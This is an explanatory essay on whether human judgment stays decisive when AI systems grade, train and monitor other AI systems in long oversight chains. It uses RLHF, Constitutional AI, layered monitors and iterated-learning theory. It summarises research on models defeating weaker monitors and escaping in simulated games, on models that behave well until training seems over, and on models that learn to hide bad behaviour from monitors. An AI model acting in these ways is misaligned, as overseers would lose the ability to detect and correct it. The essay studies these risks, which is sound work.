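# Does human judgment still decide when AI systems oversee AI systems in long chains?

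## How AI systems came to oversee other AI systems

AI oversight is the work of grading an AI system's outputs, training the system on those grades, monitoring it in use and correcting it when it goes wrong. An *overseer* is a person or another AI system that does any of this work. People once did most of the grading for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but developers now hand a large part of it to other AI systems. When one overseer trains or checks a second, which in turn trains or checks a third, they form an *oversight chain*. Each step of the chain is a *level*, counted from the people at its start.

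Some plans for supervising very capable AI use many levels of oversight, and it is an open question whether the judgment of the people at the first level still decides anything at the last. The question arose from a fairly ordinary engineering problem, the cost of human grading.

### Training from human feedback

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question usefully or to refuse a dangerous one. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first tried on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the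 time, in three steps.

First, 40 contractors who had passed a screening test wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, the *reward model*. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the language model towards answers that scored well, with no human labelling.

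The contractors preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

RLHF already involves a small amount of delegation, because the contractors' rankings train the reward model, which then does the grading that shapes the language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues made this point later the same year in *Constitutional AI* (2022), and extended the delegation considerably.

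### From human comparisons to written principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label any output as harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles in plain English and called these, together with a few worked examples, a constitution.

Their method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply. The researchers then tell it to criticise its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. They train a fresh model on the rewrites.

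The second stage replaces the contractors with an *AI judge*, a model that scores or compares another model's outputs in place of a person. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt, and the judge, which is a separate model, picks the better one according to one of the 16 principles. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge gives each answer a probability, say 70 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second, and those probabilities become the label. As in RLHF, a reward model then learns from the labels, and the assistant trains against the reward model.

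The AI judge supplied all 182,831 comparisons about harm, about 57 percent of the comparisons in the training data. People supplied the other 135,296, all about helpfulness. Models also wrote 140,335 of the prompts for the harm comparisons, and people wrote the other 42,496. A model applied the sentence people had written about the wise and friendly person, judging for each pair what such a person would say.

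In the researchers' tests, crowdworkers who chatted with the resulting assistants found them less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human comparisons. But with too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Someone had to read these replies and judge them to be bad. The researchers then rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

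Bai and colleagues wrote that the approach could supervise powerful systems only if the supervising model's abilities kept pace with those of the model it supervised, and only if the supervisor stayed aligned with the goals people intended. They also warned that it meant "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making". *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how OpenAI, like Anthropic, used AI to supervise AI. OpenAI built classifiers on GPT-4 to check whether GPT-4's outputs broke a set of human-written rules, and fed the results back as rewards.

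### How judges form a chain

The chain is short when there is a single AI judge. People write principles, the judge applies them, and a model learns from the verdicts. The chain grows when the newly trained model helps to judge the next one. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published in 2025, describes the general method and calls it *recursive oversight*.

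The recipe starts with an imperfect reward signal, R, which might be the approval of human evaluators. The developer trains AI assistants on R, then uses their help to build a better signal, R′. New assistants can learn from R′ and help build R″, and so on for as long as each signal improves on the last. The target is R\*, a signal that would reward the answers that really are good, but which nobody can observe directly.

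The gap between R and R\* matters more as models become more capable. Anthropic compares this to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing they are wrong. Similarly, if a model can predict its evaluators' mistakes, training against R will reward it for exploiting them. Recursive oversight attempts to close the gap gradually, but Anthropic presents the repeated improvement as an ideal, not as something anyone has shown to work indefinitely.

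In two older proposals, people use each model to help train the next. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which a person trains a first agent on a simple task, and that agent then helps the person evaluate a second agent on a harder one. For instance, an agent that can summarise a plot and check the prose helps the person grade an agent that writes novels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by splitting them up among several copies of the current model. The next model learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, and the process repeats.

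Protocols for scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors) remain mostly plans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using them in production. The chains that developers do run are shorter and less formal, and some serve a different purpose.

### Training chains and review chains

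In a *training chain*, each model's verdicts become training data or rewards for the next model and so shape its behaviour. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes one simple way to build such a chain, called bootstrapping. A developer training a new model can use the previous generation, which it has already aligned, as the judge. A developer that did this at every release would add a level each time, and might end up with a long chain without deciding to build one.

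In a *review chain*, one model checks the actions of another that is already running, and allows them, blocks them or passes them to a further reviewer. Shah and colleagues recommend arranging monitors in layers. The first should be cheap to run and catch nearly everything suspicious, along with many false alarms, then send those cases to slower, more precise and more expensive monitors. A mistake in a review chain affects the case being reviewed, and a later reviewer may still correct it, whereas a mistake in a training chain can carry over into the next model, which may go on to judge others.

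The same model can serve in both kinds of chain, and the two can merge if a developer trains a model on its monitors' verdicts. Shah and colleagues advise caution about this step because a model trained against its own monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

### Why developers delegate

Shah and colleagues write, "Human oversight is, and will continue to be, expensive." Even if experts with good AI assistance could determine whether any single action of a very powerful model was acceptable, checking every action during training would cost too much, and checking every action after release would cost even more.

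A modest amount of careful oversight will probably keep a system from doing harm in the average case, but it is much less likely to catch rare failures, such as a model that behaves well until it finds convincing evidence that its training is over. Finding such failures requires reviewing an enormous number of cases, many of them constructed to provoke the failure. That is too many for a team of experts to review, but a cheap AI judge can do it.

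AI systems' work can also be too difficult for people to judge. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to evaluate a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than human champions do. The person would often be unable to tell how good the move is. Anthropic adds that experts disagree with one another on hard problems, which makes their verdicts noisy, and that human overseers also make systematic mistakes. Hiring more of the same people would average out the noise but not the systematic mistakes.

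According to the Google DeepMind plan, AI judges that use few resources are less accurate than more resource-intensive oversight, and they will typically be weaker than the systems they judge. A judge could also be misaligned and let another model's bad behaviour pass. The plan therefore calls for judges that detect when their judgments are uncertain and request help from a better source.

By late 2026, review chains were ordinary practice. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the company's internal monitoring. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Humans respond after all four. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes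 it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

AI developers also use automation in safety testing before release. In a pilot check of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations between people and an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the safety-relevant properties of those replies.

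### Where people enter

A point in the chain where new human judgment enters, or a fixed record of earlier human judgment, is an *anchor*. Current practice has four main ones:

- People write the principles that AI judges apply. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop such principles in future. Once written, a list of this kind is a fixed record.
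- People label examples. The contractors' rankings in RLHF are the classic case, and the handful of worked examples that an AI judge receives with its instructions is a much smaller one.
- People audit the results. This may be a *spot check*, a human review of a small sample of the cases that AI overseers have decided, or something much larger. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.
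- People give final approval. They decide whether to release a model, and what to do about a case that the monitors have flagged.

People tend to supply principles and labels near the start of a chain, and audits and approval near its end. The levels in between may involve no people. Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification are exceptions because both put a person at every level, at least in theory.

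Leike and colleagues expected in 2018 that the person would do "a smaller and smaller part" of the evaluating as the number of levels grew. They left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next. The head of a large company can do little of its work and still make its main decisions. Similarly, a person who does less of the evaluating doesn't necessarily have less say, but could come to have less.

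People set a standard at the start of a chain, and every later level applies it through a model with its own tendencies. The worry is that where the two conflict, each level may give a little more weight to the model's tendencies. After enough levels, the verdicts might be nearly the same even if the people at the start had judged differently, while everyone involved still believed that the chain was enforcing what people had decided.

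## What it means for human judgment to be decisive

Whether human judgment decides anything at the far end of an oversight chain depends on what would have happened if people had judged differently.

### Human influence and model influence

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that force an assistant to trade one value against another. In one request, a user who will face a company's board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50 percent of IT costs. One developer might want its assistant to write the paragraph as asked, because the user is responsible for the claim, while another might want the assistant to add a caveat anyway.

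A model also has a default here, the verdict it would give if nobody had supplied a standard. If the people in charge want the caveat and the model's default is to leave it out, the request is a *contested case*, one where the human standard and a model's default would give different verdicts. Only contested cases can show whose standard a chain enforces, because where people and models agree, the verdict is the same either way.

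*Human influence* is how much the enforced verdicts on contested cases would change if people judged differently while the models stayed the same. *Model influence* is how much those verdicts would change if other models replaced the current ones while the human input stayed the same. Human judgment is decisive when human influence is high and model influence is low. These are working definitions, not established terms.

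They are probably closest to two conditions for human control that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to a person's reasons. "Tracing" requires that an observer can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood it and could have influenced it. Human influence is a version of tracking that experiments can measure, while tracing is more about who is responsible.

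The phrase "if people had judged differently" means giving people a different standard while keeping everything else about their work the same, including their hours, the examples they label and the forms they sign. If the new standard would change the rules, labels or refusals they hand in, one can ask whether that change reaches the end of the chain. A new standard that would never change what they hand in has no influence, however important their position looks.

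### The swap test

An experiment based on these definitions could run four versions of the same chain, one for each combination of two groups of people, A and B, and two sets of models, 1 and 2. It would compare their verdicts on a fixed list of 100 requests like the one about the cloud. Group A wants the assistant to write what the user asks for, and group B wants a caveat. Models 1 leave the caveat out by default, and models 2 put it in.

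With invented numbers, the chains might require a caveat on this many of the 100 requests:

| | Models 1 (default: no caveat) | Models 2 (default: caveat) |
|---|---|---|
| People A (want no caveat) | 0 | 70 |
| People B (want a caveat) | 30 | 100 |

Of the 100 verdicts, swapping the people changes 30 and swapping the models changes 70, regardless of who or what fills the other role. Human influence is therefore 30 percent and model influence 70 percent, so the people get some of what they want but are not decisive.

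The two figures add up to 100 in this example only because each verdict follows either the people or the models. They may not add up to 100 in a real chain, where a rule might change the verdicts of one set of models, which apply it strictly, but barely affect those of another set. The two columns would then give different figures for human influence, so the test needs all four chains, not just three.

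The result also depends on which people and models are swapped in. If groups A and B hardly disagree, exchanging them will change little, even in a chain that follows people perfectly. If models 2 are much less capable than models 1, some verdicts will change because models 2 make more mistakes. Training is also partly random, so two runs with the same people and the same models will disagree on some cases. An experimenter would have to measure how often this happens and allow for it.

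Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran about half of this test, on a single level, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on preference data. Christian and colleagues built reward models on two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with the same preference data and training settings. They then had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

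The Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. In an earlier pair, which one developer had trained on the same preferences, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. When Christian and colleagues trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The Llama and Gemma models came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both. Another team's pair still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team had used a method that preserves more of the base model.

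So model influence was substantial after one level of training. Human influence is harder to judge from these results. Christian and colleagues swapped one preference dataset for another, and the gap between the base models hardly changed. But the datasets weren't chosen for having annotators who disagreed with each other about freedom and love, so the swap was a weak test of human influence. A better test would start with two groups of people known to disagree.

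### Four test cases

Human influence is different from the amount of human input, accuracy, and formal authority to approve, though it is easily confused with them. Four cases show the differences.

Suppose a developer's constitution contains one sentence telling the assistant to add a caveat to any overconfident business claim. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as writing that its model "sees each principle many times during training". If the developer had written the opposite sentence, thousands of training verdicts might have flipped, and the finished assistant would treat the board paragraph differently. One sentence can therefore have a lot of influence, but how much depends on the sentence. Changing "choose the wiser answer" to "choose the more ethical answer" might flip hardly any verdicts, because the judge has to fill in what either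 word requires.

Now suppose that people supply a million labels, all on cases where the model already agreed with them. The labels confirm, for instance, that an assistant shouldn't insult a user who asks for directions. On contested cases this enormous effort has no influence at all. Two groups who disagreed completely about the board paragraph would have handed in the same million labels, and the same chain would have come out. (The labels aren't useless. If someone later swapped in a model with worse manners, they would correct it.)

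Written guidance can have the same weakness. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the new examples had "overdetermined answers" and did not show what OpenAI wanted in difficult cases.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a way to estimate how much each human comparison in the training data raises or lowers a reward model's error on a separate set of test examples. If the test examples were contested cases, a calculation like this could show which comparisons affected the model's error on those cases, at least at the first level of a chain.

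A model can also match people by coincidence. Buyl and colleagues inferred how human annotators ranked 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from the answers they preferred when the principles conflicted. They did the same for several AI models and measured how far each model's ranking differed from the human one, from 0 percent for identical rankings to 100 percent for reversed ones. The ranking of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they used as released, differed by 16.1 percent from that of one dataset's annotators and by 52.8 percent from that of another's.

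Buyl and colleagues suggest that the first result arose because the annotators and DeepSeek-V3 both tended to put helpfulness first, rather than because the model was following its annotators. If the annotators had cared more about safety, an off-the-shelf model would still have ranked the principles the same way, so its accuracy would have dropped while its human influence stayed at zero. Conversely, an overseer that misread its instructions and inverted every verdict would be under complete human influence and get everything wrong, so a high figure for human influence doesn't by itself mean that people are getting what they want. Whether influence matters when the results are good anyway is a separate question, which arises again with predicted human judgment.

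In the last case, a manager must approve every batch of verdicts and signs whatever the models put forward. The manager has full formal authority, since a refusal would stop the batch. But human influence is again zero, because a manager who held the opposite standard and also signed everything would have approved the same batches.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) similarly asks whether people who rapidly endorse whatever a machine proposes have the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest it. A person can also lose influence without becoming a rubber stamp. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. The participants formally made every decision, but seeing the score moved their decisions towards it without making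 them more accurate.

Institutions can look for the crudest form of rubber-stamping. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits to find officials who approve AI recommendations faster than anyone could check them. Taking longer doesn't prove that an official's judgment was decisive, because the official may read everything carefully and still defer to the AI.

A whole organisation can have authority over an AI system without influencing what it does. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish who checks a system from who may set or revise its goal, and hold that people or institutions must keep the power to set the goal even where machines do all the routine checking. They cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. The airline didn't allow this, and argued that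 the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument. Air Canada was answerable for a policy that nobody at the company had chosen, so holding people responsible for a system's standards doesn't show that they chose those standards.

### Dilution and missed misbehaviour

*Dilution* is the decline in human influence as an oversight chain gets longer. A chain can also fail in a more familiar way, by letting a misbehaving model through. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely this failure is over several levels of oversight.

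They set up four games between a "Houdini", a model that tries to defeat oversight, and a "Guard", typically a less capable model that tries to stop it. In Mafia, five Guards try to work out which other player is secretly the killer. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard picks the winner. In the third game, the Guard looks for a flaw that the Houdini has planted in a computer program. In the fourth, the Guard tries to prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis.

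Engels and colleagues used the results to give each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. A Guard with rating *G* beats a Houdini with rating *H* with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about one game in eleven. These ratings were then related to each model's general ability, measured by its score in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

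Engels and colleagues call repeated bootstrapping *nested scalable oversight*. Each model acts as the Guard for a somewhat stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Three steps with an 80 percent chance each succeed together only 51 percent of the time. They estimated success rates of 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the code game and 9.4 percent in the escape game, for a final model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability and with the best number of steps. The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

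These are projections. Engels and colleagues tested only single-step games, assumed the steps in a chain were independent, and prompted the Houdinis to be deceptive. The models they used spanned 274 points of general ability, so a 400-point gap is outside the range they observed.

Better estimates would still not measure dilution, which concerns whose standard the chain enforces. Computing a success rate requires knowing who won. In Mafia the deal of the roles settles this, and in Debate the dataset lists the right answer. People who disagree about the cloud paragraph would all agree that a planted flaw is a flaw and that a Guard who misses it has failed. The success rate therefore measures how well the chain enforces a standard that people already agree on.

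How well a chain catches flaws and escape attempts is separate from whether human judgment decides its verdicts. A chain could catch every planted flaw and every model that tries to escape, even if the models alone decide contested cases. Another chain could preserve people's standard down to the last level and still be fooled there by a clever model.

Lengthening the chain may ease one of the two problems while worsening the other. In Engels and colleagues' calculations, adding steps often helps the Guards because each one faces a smaller gap in ability. Under some settings, using the best number of steps raises the chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. A developer who chose the chain's length on these grounds might pick a long one, and if dilution is real, each added level would reduce human influence somewhat.

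### The argument for dilution

The case for expecting dilution rests on four premises:

1. The input people give leaves many cases unsettled.
2. Each overseer settles those cases by its own dispositions, meaning the tendencies it brings from its own training.
3. The next overseer learns from those verdicts, or someone checks it against them.
4. Little new human judgment enters along the way.

So human influence falls as the chain gets longer.

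The conclusion follows only if the first premise holds at every level. If the first AI judge filled the gaps that people had left, and every later model copied its verdicts perfectly, human influence would drop once and then stay constant. But the verdicts each level passes to the next also leave gaps. A model that learns from a finite set of verdicts has to guess the standard behind them, and may guess wrongly even about a case that people had settled. It also can't tell which verdicts came from people's principles and which from the previous judge. How quickly human influence falls depends on how much of it each level preserves.

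**Premise 1.** Even a perfectly clear principle can leave open what it requires in a particular case, as Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. Buyl and colleagues distinguish cases where the relevant principles all favour the same answer, cases where they conflict, and cases where none favours either answer. They had GPT-4o judge which answer each of 21 principles favoured in two datasets of human preferences, and found a conflict in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs of answers. Razeghi concludes that where principles conflict or give no guidance, whoever labels the cases holds the real power. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

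If 16 principles leave gaps, a developer can write 200 and attach examples. This probably shrinks the share of unsettled cases but doesn't eliminate it. Buyl and colleagues explain that new principles cover some of the cases on which the old ones gave no guidance, but are likely to create new conflicts. Making principles narrower reduces the conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. Zhang and colleagues found frequent disagreement among models, but they designed their requests to be dilemmas, so this is weak evidence of how often everyday requests are unsettled. The premise seems secure for a minority of cases, some of which could be important.

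**Premise 2.** Zhang and colleagues gave three models from different companies the full 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and had them judge whether various answers complied with it. Any two of the models agreed about 70 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

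Human judges also disagree, and if the disagreement is only noise, it would tend to average out over many verdicts. Consistent leans would remain, and Zhang and colleagues found such leans when models answered requests on which the guidance was ambiguous. Claude models, for instance, tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. Showing what AI judges add of their own would take more evidence than this, but the premise requires only that they add something systematic.

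A deeper objection is that a model's dispositions already come from humans, since models learn them from an enormous body of human writing and then from human feedback. When a judge falls back on its default, it is relying on something people wrote, so perhaps human judgment still decides the case indirectly.

But human writing contains many standards, including arguments for letting adults make their own mistakes and arguments for protecting them. Which of these training selects depends on the mix of texts and the details of the method. Llama and Gemma both learned from human writing, yet Christian and colleagues traced the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" back to the original models, before any preference training. Both values are human, so human origin alone can't settle which one a reward model should favour. Similarly, a judge who applied a foreign country's laws would be using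 rules made by people, but not by the people the court serves.

The objection has some force where people choose a model for its dispositions. Christian and colleagues call the choice of a base model "as much a consideration of values as of performance". If a developer picked Gemma because it favoured relationships, and would have picked Llama if the developer had wanted something else, then a different human judgment would have led to different verdicts, which counts as human influence under the definition. Even though people wrote every word of Gemma's training data, a developer who picked Gemma because it was cheap has not influenced the verdicts in this way.

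The best reply to the third premise is probably that later overseers need not rely on the verdicts of earlier ones, because a developer can give every level the original constitution and labels. This should help to preserve whatever people settled, but it can't supply human judgments on questions they left open.

Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave exactly the same record, a monitor that reads only the record can't classify both correctly, and that adding more monitors with the same record doesn't help. Their example is a reference in a scientific paper, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. Only a search outside the paper can settle whether it does. Similarly, two groups of people might write the same constitution and disagree about the board paragraph. An overseer at level ten can't tell which group wrote the constitution by rereading it.

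Premise 4 is arguably false for the chains that developers run today. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement". It also warns that the person at the end of the process is quickly becoming its weakest part as AI outputs grow longer and more complex.

One could also argue that human judgment doesn't have to enter at every step. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), which is about AI agents in military targeting, takes seriously the objection that human judgment during development and testing is enough. It replies that when such agents combine and interpret intelligence earlier in the targeting process, human judgment at that stage becomes ineffectual.

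For oversight chains, the critic is right about any case that the developers foresaw and tested. Testing helps less with cases that nobody thought of, or that arise only because a later model can do something earlier ones could not. The number of such cases depends on how long the chain runs without new human input, which developers can decide. They can't do much about the gaps in written principles, but they can put people back into the chain, provided those people are able to judge what they see.

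## Why a chain without new human input forgets its starting point

A training chain without new human input works much like the passing on of a language, which everyone learns from people who had to learn it themselves. Researchers model this process as *iterated learning*. The first learner sees some examples, such as utterances paired with the objects they describe, and works out which language probably produced them. That learner then produces new examples for a second learner, who sees nothing else, and so on. In an oversight chain, standards take the place of languages, and verdicts that of utterances.

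### What each learner adds

Examples alone rarely settle what a learner should conclude. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, imagine a listener who hears "I bought a bear at the farmers' market", though the word might have been "pear". The sound fits "bear" perfectly and "pear" slightly less well, say 1 against 0.8. But before hearing the word, the listener would have given "pear" a 90 percent chance and "bear" 10 percent. Multiplying each chance by its fit gives 0.72 for "pear" and 0.1 for "bear", so the listener should be 88 percent sure the word was "pear".

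The listener's probabilities before hearing the word are the *prior*, and those afterwards are the *posterior*. Bayes' rule, the multiplication above, turns the prior into the posterior. An overseer's prior expresses its dispositions as numbers. The lower the prior for a standard, the more evidence the overseer needs to adopt it.

A single correction of this kind usually helps, because people buy more pears than bears. In a chain, though, every learner corrects the one before. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes a 1932 experiment in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed someone a picture of an owl, asked them to draw it from memory, and passed the drawing to the next person, who did the same. After 20 rounds, the drawing showed a cat.

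In a more controlled experiment, a descending line became an ascending one after nine learners. Each participant saw a horizontal bar and learned, over 50 trials with feedback, how tall a second bar should be. They then answered 50 test items without feedback, and their answers became the training examples for the next participant. Some chains began with a descending relationship, where a wider first bar meant a shorter second bar, and others with an ascending, U-shaped or random one. Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on the ascending line, three settled on a descending line, and one hadn't settled after nine learners. The participants' prior expectations seem to have strongly favoured the ascending line without ruling out the descending one.

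### The convergence theorem

Griffiths and Kalish proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007) that any chain of learners should forget its starting point if it meets two main conditions. All the learners share the same prior, and each one *samples* from its posterior, so a learner that considers a standard 70 percent likely after seeing the evidence adopts it 70 percent of the time.

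Suppose one learner holds standard *j*. The probability that the next learner adopts standard *i* is

q(i | j) = Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d | j).

Here *d* is a possible set of examples. For each set, the formula multiplies the chance that a teacher with standard *j* would produce it by the chance that a learner who saw it would adopt standard *i*. It then adds up the results for all possible sets.

According to the theorem, the probability that the last learner in a long chain holds standard *i* approaches P(i), the prior probability of *i*, whatever the first learner saw. The proof has two parts. First, imagine a teacher whose standard came from the prior. The examples then turn up exactly as often as the learner expects, and the learner's standard has the same distribution as the teacher's:

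Σ_j q(i | j) P(j) = Σ_d P(i | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | i) P(i) = P(i).

So a chain that has reached the prior stays there. Second, each learner depends only on the one before, which makes the process a *Markov chain*. Standard results show that a Markov chain with a finite number of states has only one such resting point and approaches it from any start, if it can reach every state from every other and doesn't cycle. The prior influences every level of the chain, but the people at the start supply their evidence only once.

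The second part of the theorem fails if learners can never confuse one standard with another. If every example were free of error and fitted only one standard, each learner would copy its teacher perfectly and the starting point would last forever. Otherwise the theorem holds, however many examples each learner sees. Running many judges in parallel doesn't preserve the starting point either. Griffiths and Kalish derived the same limit for a very large population in which each new learner learns from a random member of the previous generation.

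### Two standards, one example per level

Griffiths and Kalish's example with two languages shows how fast the forgetting can be. Suppose people want a caveat in the paragraph for the company's board, and the models' default is to leave it out. Each overseer gives the human standard a prior of 0.2 and the default 0.8. It sees one verdict on a contested case from the level before, and this verdict matches that level's standard 90 percent of the time.

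If the verdict favours the caveat, the overseer's posterior for the human standard is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.69; otherwise it is 0.03. People who want the caveat will favour it in 90 percent of their verdicts, so the first overseer adopts their standard with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.63.

Measuring human influence requires a comparison with the case where people wanted no caveat. In that case, the first overseer would have adopted the caveat standard with probability 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 0.09. If each overseer enforces the standard it holds, human influence after one level is the difference between 0.63 and 0.09 (0.53 using unrounded figures). This is also the *retention rate*, *r*, the share of human influence that survives one level. Each further level multiplies human influence by *r*, so after *n* levels it is rⁿ.

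We can calculate the models' influence the same way, by replacing them with models that have the opposite prior, 0.8 for the caveat and 0.2 against.

| Level | Chance of the caveat standard if people want it | Chance if people don't want it | Human influence | Model influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
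| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |

From the second level on, the models have more influence than people over which standard an overseer holds. As the chain grows longer, the chance that an overseer holds the standard people asked for approaches one fifth. Even that agreement is coincidental, because the overseer would hold the same standard just as often if people had asked for the opposite.

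These figures assume that every example is contested. Uncontested examples contain no information about the teacher's standard, so they lower *r* in proportion to their share of the data. If only one example in five is contested, slightly more than the share of conflicts Buyl and colleagues found in preference data, *r* drops from 0.53 to about 0.11.

### The data-processing inequality

The *data-processing inequality*, a result from information theory, applies to every chain of this form, including those whose learners don't follow Bayes' rule. If each step sees only the output of the previous step, no step can contain more information about the starting point than the one before it. Later steps can't recover lost information unless someone reintroduces it from the original source.

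In the example with two standards, suppose people are equally likely to want the caveat or not, so their choice is one bit of information. The first overseer's standard contains about 0.24 bits of information about that choice, and the second's contains about 0.07.

The inequality only rules out gains in information, so a chain could still lose nothing. Preserving information also doesn't guarantee obedience. In a chain that Griffiths and Kalish mention, every learner adopts the opposite of its teacher's language, so all the information survives, yet half of the learners speak the wrong language. The convergence theorem shows that a chain will lose information, but only under stronger assumptions. Neither result covers a chain whose later levels have a second source, such as the original written principles.

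### Evidence from chains of models

Neural networks aren't ideal Bayesian learners, so experiments are needed to test whether they behave this way. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a 2021 simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten simple networks each. The networks learned "monotone" quantifiers slightly more easily than others. These are quantifiers such as "at least three", which remain true when more of the things being counted are added. From random starting points, the chain came to produce monotone quantifiers.

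Two papers from 2024 looked for the same effect in language models. In Zhu and Griffiths (2024), *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, GPT-4's weights stayed fixed, and it learned only from its prompt. In one task, the prompt gave a man's current age and GPT-4 predicted how long he would live. The researchers then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, put it in a fresh prompt, and repeated this for 12 steps in each of 100 chains. They estimated that the chains took two steps to converge for lifespans, one for coin flips, eight for the reigns of pharaohs and eleven for box-office takings. The theorem predicts fast forgetting when each prompt contains very little information, as in these tests, where most prompts contained a single number.

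In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) planted a bias to see whether a chain would magnify it. A model saw examples of which objects made a light go on, wrote down a rule covering five objects, and used the rule to make examples for the next round. To plant the bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added an unrelated instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The correct rule left the screen's effect undetermined, but over the rounds the models became increasingly likely to list it as "off". The researchers tried six strengths of bias. Where the examples gave only weak evidence, the models ended up almost certain to list the screen as "off" at five of the six strengths.

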